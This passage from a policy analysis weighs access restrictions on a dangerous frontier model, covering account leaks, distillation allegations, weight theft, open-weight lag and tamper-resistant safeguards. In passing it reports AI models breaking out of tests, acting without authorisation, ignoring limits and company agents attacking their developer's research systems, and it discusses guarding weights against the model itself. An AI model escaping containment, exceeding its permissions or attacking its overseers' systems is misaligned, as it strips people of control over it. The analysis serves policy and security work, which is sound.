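Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report, but that does not confirm every detail. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. If the reported dates are right, the failure to notice for two weeks is more worrying than the original lapse, because monitoring should catch people who get past the entry checks.

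Some leaks are likely even in a careful programme. Suppose 200 organisations each let 50 people use a model, and each person has a one in 100,000 chance per month of losing control of their access. Over six months, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should plan for a leak. The developer can close a stolen account once it discovers the theft, so the damage depends on how long discovery takes.

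Developers also face people who open false accounts in bulk. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that get around this restriction. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Such a network would have more trouble entering a programme with 200 vetted members than a service open to anyone with a payment card.

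### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without obtaining its weights. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes such authorised use from covert copying by outsiders.

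A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and a company distilling its own model can train the student on all of those probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so it has to collect a large number of answers to compensate. It would especially want the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which American developers mostly hide.

The developers made several allegations in 2026:

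| Accuser and date | Accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges; about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June; almost 25,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September | Seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba from May to July |
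| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot | Over 15,000 users sending similar requests in July |

The June figures come from Anthropic's letter to two senators, as reported on Euronext. The September figures for Alibaba come from ThePrint. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice.

Even the largest total is small compared with the data used in pre-training. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 300 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the 20 trillion in the earlier example of a training run. A rival still needs its own capable model and a large supply of chips. Distillation is a shortcut in the later stages of training, where a modest number of good examples can greatly improve a model.

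Outsiders have confirmed parts of Anthropic's February account. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how those companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They traced DeepSeek's activity back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. OpenAI had separately told a House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' answers. A writer for Just Security treats OpenAI's statement as corroboration of Anthropic's account.

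However, the agencies and the companies are not neutral, because the US government is competing with China and both companies lose business to cheaper Chinese models. Some evidence comes from people without those interests. According to The Stack, eight researchers from seven institutions published work suggesting that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain American models' hidden reasoning.

How much distillation improved any particular model is much less certain. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials said in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 depended on distillation, researchers answered that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's later disclosure provides only some of the missing evidence. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* dates the start of the campaign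 to 1 July and a burst of up to 16,000 requests to 24 and 25 July. That burst cannot have helped to train Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. OpenAI was also unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation.

The newest allegation has even weaker support. In October, anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train their latest models. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove this.

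The same article reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data distillers collected from it by about 90% to 99%. The sources said this pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI. If both claims are true, some distillation moves to whichever comparable model is easiest to copy, so restricting a single model would slow distillers less than its developer's figures suggest.

A model distilled from another model's answers does not come with the original's classifiers or account checks, because these run separately on the developer's computers. The new model could still pick up the original's tendency to ignore limits, depending on which answers it trained on. A company that distilled a model with a record of containment failures would need to test the new model for the same behaviour.

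### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice.

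The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

| Security level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to about $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to about $10,000 |
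| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to about $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | Up to about $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | Up to about $1 billion |

Each level requires more than better software. At the higher levels, a company has to keep the weights on isolated machines, give very few people access to them, and check its hardware suppliers. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

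Developers' public statements are hard to place on this scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. That is close to level 3 but falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels from 2 to 4 depending on what a model could do, but this does not show that the company had reached those levels. OpenAI's framework of the same year used its own security standards.

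OpenAI and Anthropic have since done a lot of security work, and Anthropic delayed its next model partly because of this work. An outside assessor could make the companies' security claims comparable by publishing the RAND security level each had reached, without describing its defences.

The July breach suggests that such an assessor could also ask whether the weights are safe from the model itself. Nevo and colleagues worried mainly about human attackers, but a company's own agent may start with an insider's advantages, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked its research systems. A developer that keeps a misbehaving model in-house therefore has to protect the weights from both.

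Giving weights only to approved people is a poor compromise. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta could not take back the copies. A developer that wants outsiders to study a dangerous model should generally let them work with it on the developer's machines.

### How long a restriction buys

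Even if nobody steals or copies a restricted model, another developer may build one just as capable. If that developer publishes the weights, people shut out of the original can use the new model instead. Restricting one company's model can therefore reduce misuse only for roughly as long as this takes.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. In July, the UK's AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). In September, Mozilla, which supports open models, estimated the lag at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

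The estimates agree fairly well, but each has limits. Epoch's covers general capability, averaged over many tests, which can hide a weakness in the one skill that matters. Developers can also train a model to do well on well-known tests, which would understate the lag. AISI's estimate is more relevant to break-ins, but set tasks differ from attacks on a company whose staff are actively defending it. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. If a new closed model is an unusually large advance, the past lag may be a poor guide to how long others will need to match it.

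The estimates are also of little use for judging models that companies have not released. In a LessWrong post, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead of open ones and that the gap is probably widening. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but a delay before release does lengthen a developer's lead. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it and an open model matches it four to seven months after release, the developer has had that capability to itself for seven to ten months.

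For a released model, the calculation is simple:

time bought = lag of open models − time the model was available before the restriction

| When the restriction begins | If open models trail by 4 months | If open models trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| On the planned release date | 4 months | 7 months |
| Two months after release | 2 months | 5 months |
| Five months after release | None | 2 months |

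Astra began to reach customers on 3 September 2026. If AISI's range of four to seven months applies to Astra, an open-weight model with similar cybersecurity skills would appear between early January and early April 2027. A decision in December to restrict Astra would gain about one to four months before such a model appeared.

Restricting access from the start may delay others somewhat longer than the table shows, because distillers cannot train on the model's answers. If those answers would have saved them a month, withholding the model adds a month to the delay. But the delay may also be shorter, because a competitor's closed model may offer the same capability before any open model does. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

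This changes the earlier comparison between restrictions and defence, in which a model would have raised successful attacks from 1,000 a year to 3,000. A restriction lasting four to seven months would prevent about 670 to 1,170 attacks, but the open model would then make the additional attacks possible anyway. Any lasting benefit would have to come from what defenders did in those months.

By early June, Anthropic's first Mythos Preview partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in about two months. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting people to install the repairs. Suppose defenders find 5,000 flaws a month and repair 2,000. After six months they will have repaired 12,000 and have 18,000 waiting, all of which an attacker with an equally capable model might find. An official who orders a restriction to protect against misuse should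 therefore ask how fast defenders are repairing the flaws.

The limit of four to seven months applies differently when the worry is that a model ignores its instructions, because a rival's model may be just as capable without doing so. In AISI's July incident, for example, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping Mythos 5 from customers would prevent the harm that model would do, however many open models appeared, and would fail only to the extent that customers switched to a model that behaved as badly.

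### The dispute over open release

A government could also restrict open release to try to gain more time. The argument is that users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards and nobody can recall the weights, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said in November that such models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation replied that both kinds of model have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see.

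Gilbert's reply works better for flaws in software than for dangerous skills. If researchers find that an open model can be tricked, its developer can publish a corrected version and careful users will switch to it, but a criminal who prefers the old version will keep using it.

Open release helps research. An outside scientist with the weights can look inside a model, change one part of its training and see what happens. They can also repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has lost interest or gone out of business. If OpenAI had published the weights of the main model in the Hugging Face breach, METR or any laboratory with enough chips could have tried to reproduce the behaviour, but so could anyone who wanted to exploit it.

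The case for competition is partly about price. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. A company with its own copy also need not worry that a supplier will raise prices or withdraw the model. In the industry letter on open weights, Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories stress this control as well as wider access. Brookings published an argument that policies that hinder American open-weight developers would be the greatest single threat to the country's leadership in AI.

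The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues that a government that can control a few hosted services has more power to interfere with what people may read and use. The same legal power can govern access to dangerous models and access to information, so a law would have to limit the reasons for which officials may use it.

Smaller countries have a further reason to want open models. June's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a decision in Washington can cut off customers around the world. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with a backup, either their own models or modified open ones. A hospital system in a small country may reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that no foreign official can switch off. But open weights do not remove every dependency.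 The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would only replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

These benefits come mostly from having good open models and do not require every frontier model to be open on its first day. Someone could accept all of them and still want a developer to wait before publishing a model that had just broken out of a test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes roughly this position and proposes a tiered system in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows it is safe. A model with an unexplained containment failure would presumably start near the closed end.

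The harder, practical objection is that if the United States alone banned open release, attackers could still download Chinese models, and American researchers and companies would have fewer alternatives to them. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority rather than ban open release. That might draw careful users away from Chinese models, but it would not stop anyone who deliberately chose a less safe one.

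Congress has considered a narrower measure, the CHINA FIREWALL Act. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The Act might protect the government from hidden faults in those models, but it would not stop attackers from getting the models.

Restricting open release would therefore give more than a few months' protection only if China took part or chip controls held back its developers. Neither looks dependable at present. An official who restricts one American model for fear of misuse should assume the protection will last well under a year.

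### Safeguards that survive modification

Choosing between open and closed weights would be easier if developers could build in safeguards that users could not remove. Ordinary safety training is not enough, because it teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining while training a model, and adjusted its weights to make that retraining fail. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat the protection, so a defence may work only against the attacks its designers simulated.

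Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the pre-training text. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, with no visible loss of unrelated skills. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request.

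That result was much better than earlier ones, but the barrier is low for a well-equipped attacker. Under the formula used earlier, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could perform in about nine hours. An attacker would also need the right training material, which may be harder to find than the chip.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at most jobs. But breaking into software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so removing that knowledge would leave a model unable to code well. Filtering would also do little about a model that ignores limits, because that problem comes from how the model uses ordinary knowledge.

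A developer that wants to publish a model after a containment failure can't rely on either method yet. It could pay outside experts to try to bring the behaviour back by retraining the model, with as much money and time as a serious attacker would have. They would have to do this before publication, while the developer could still withhold the weights.
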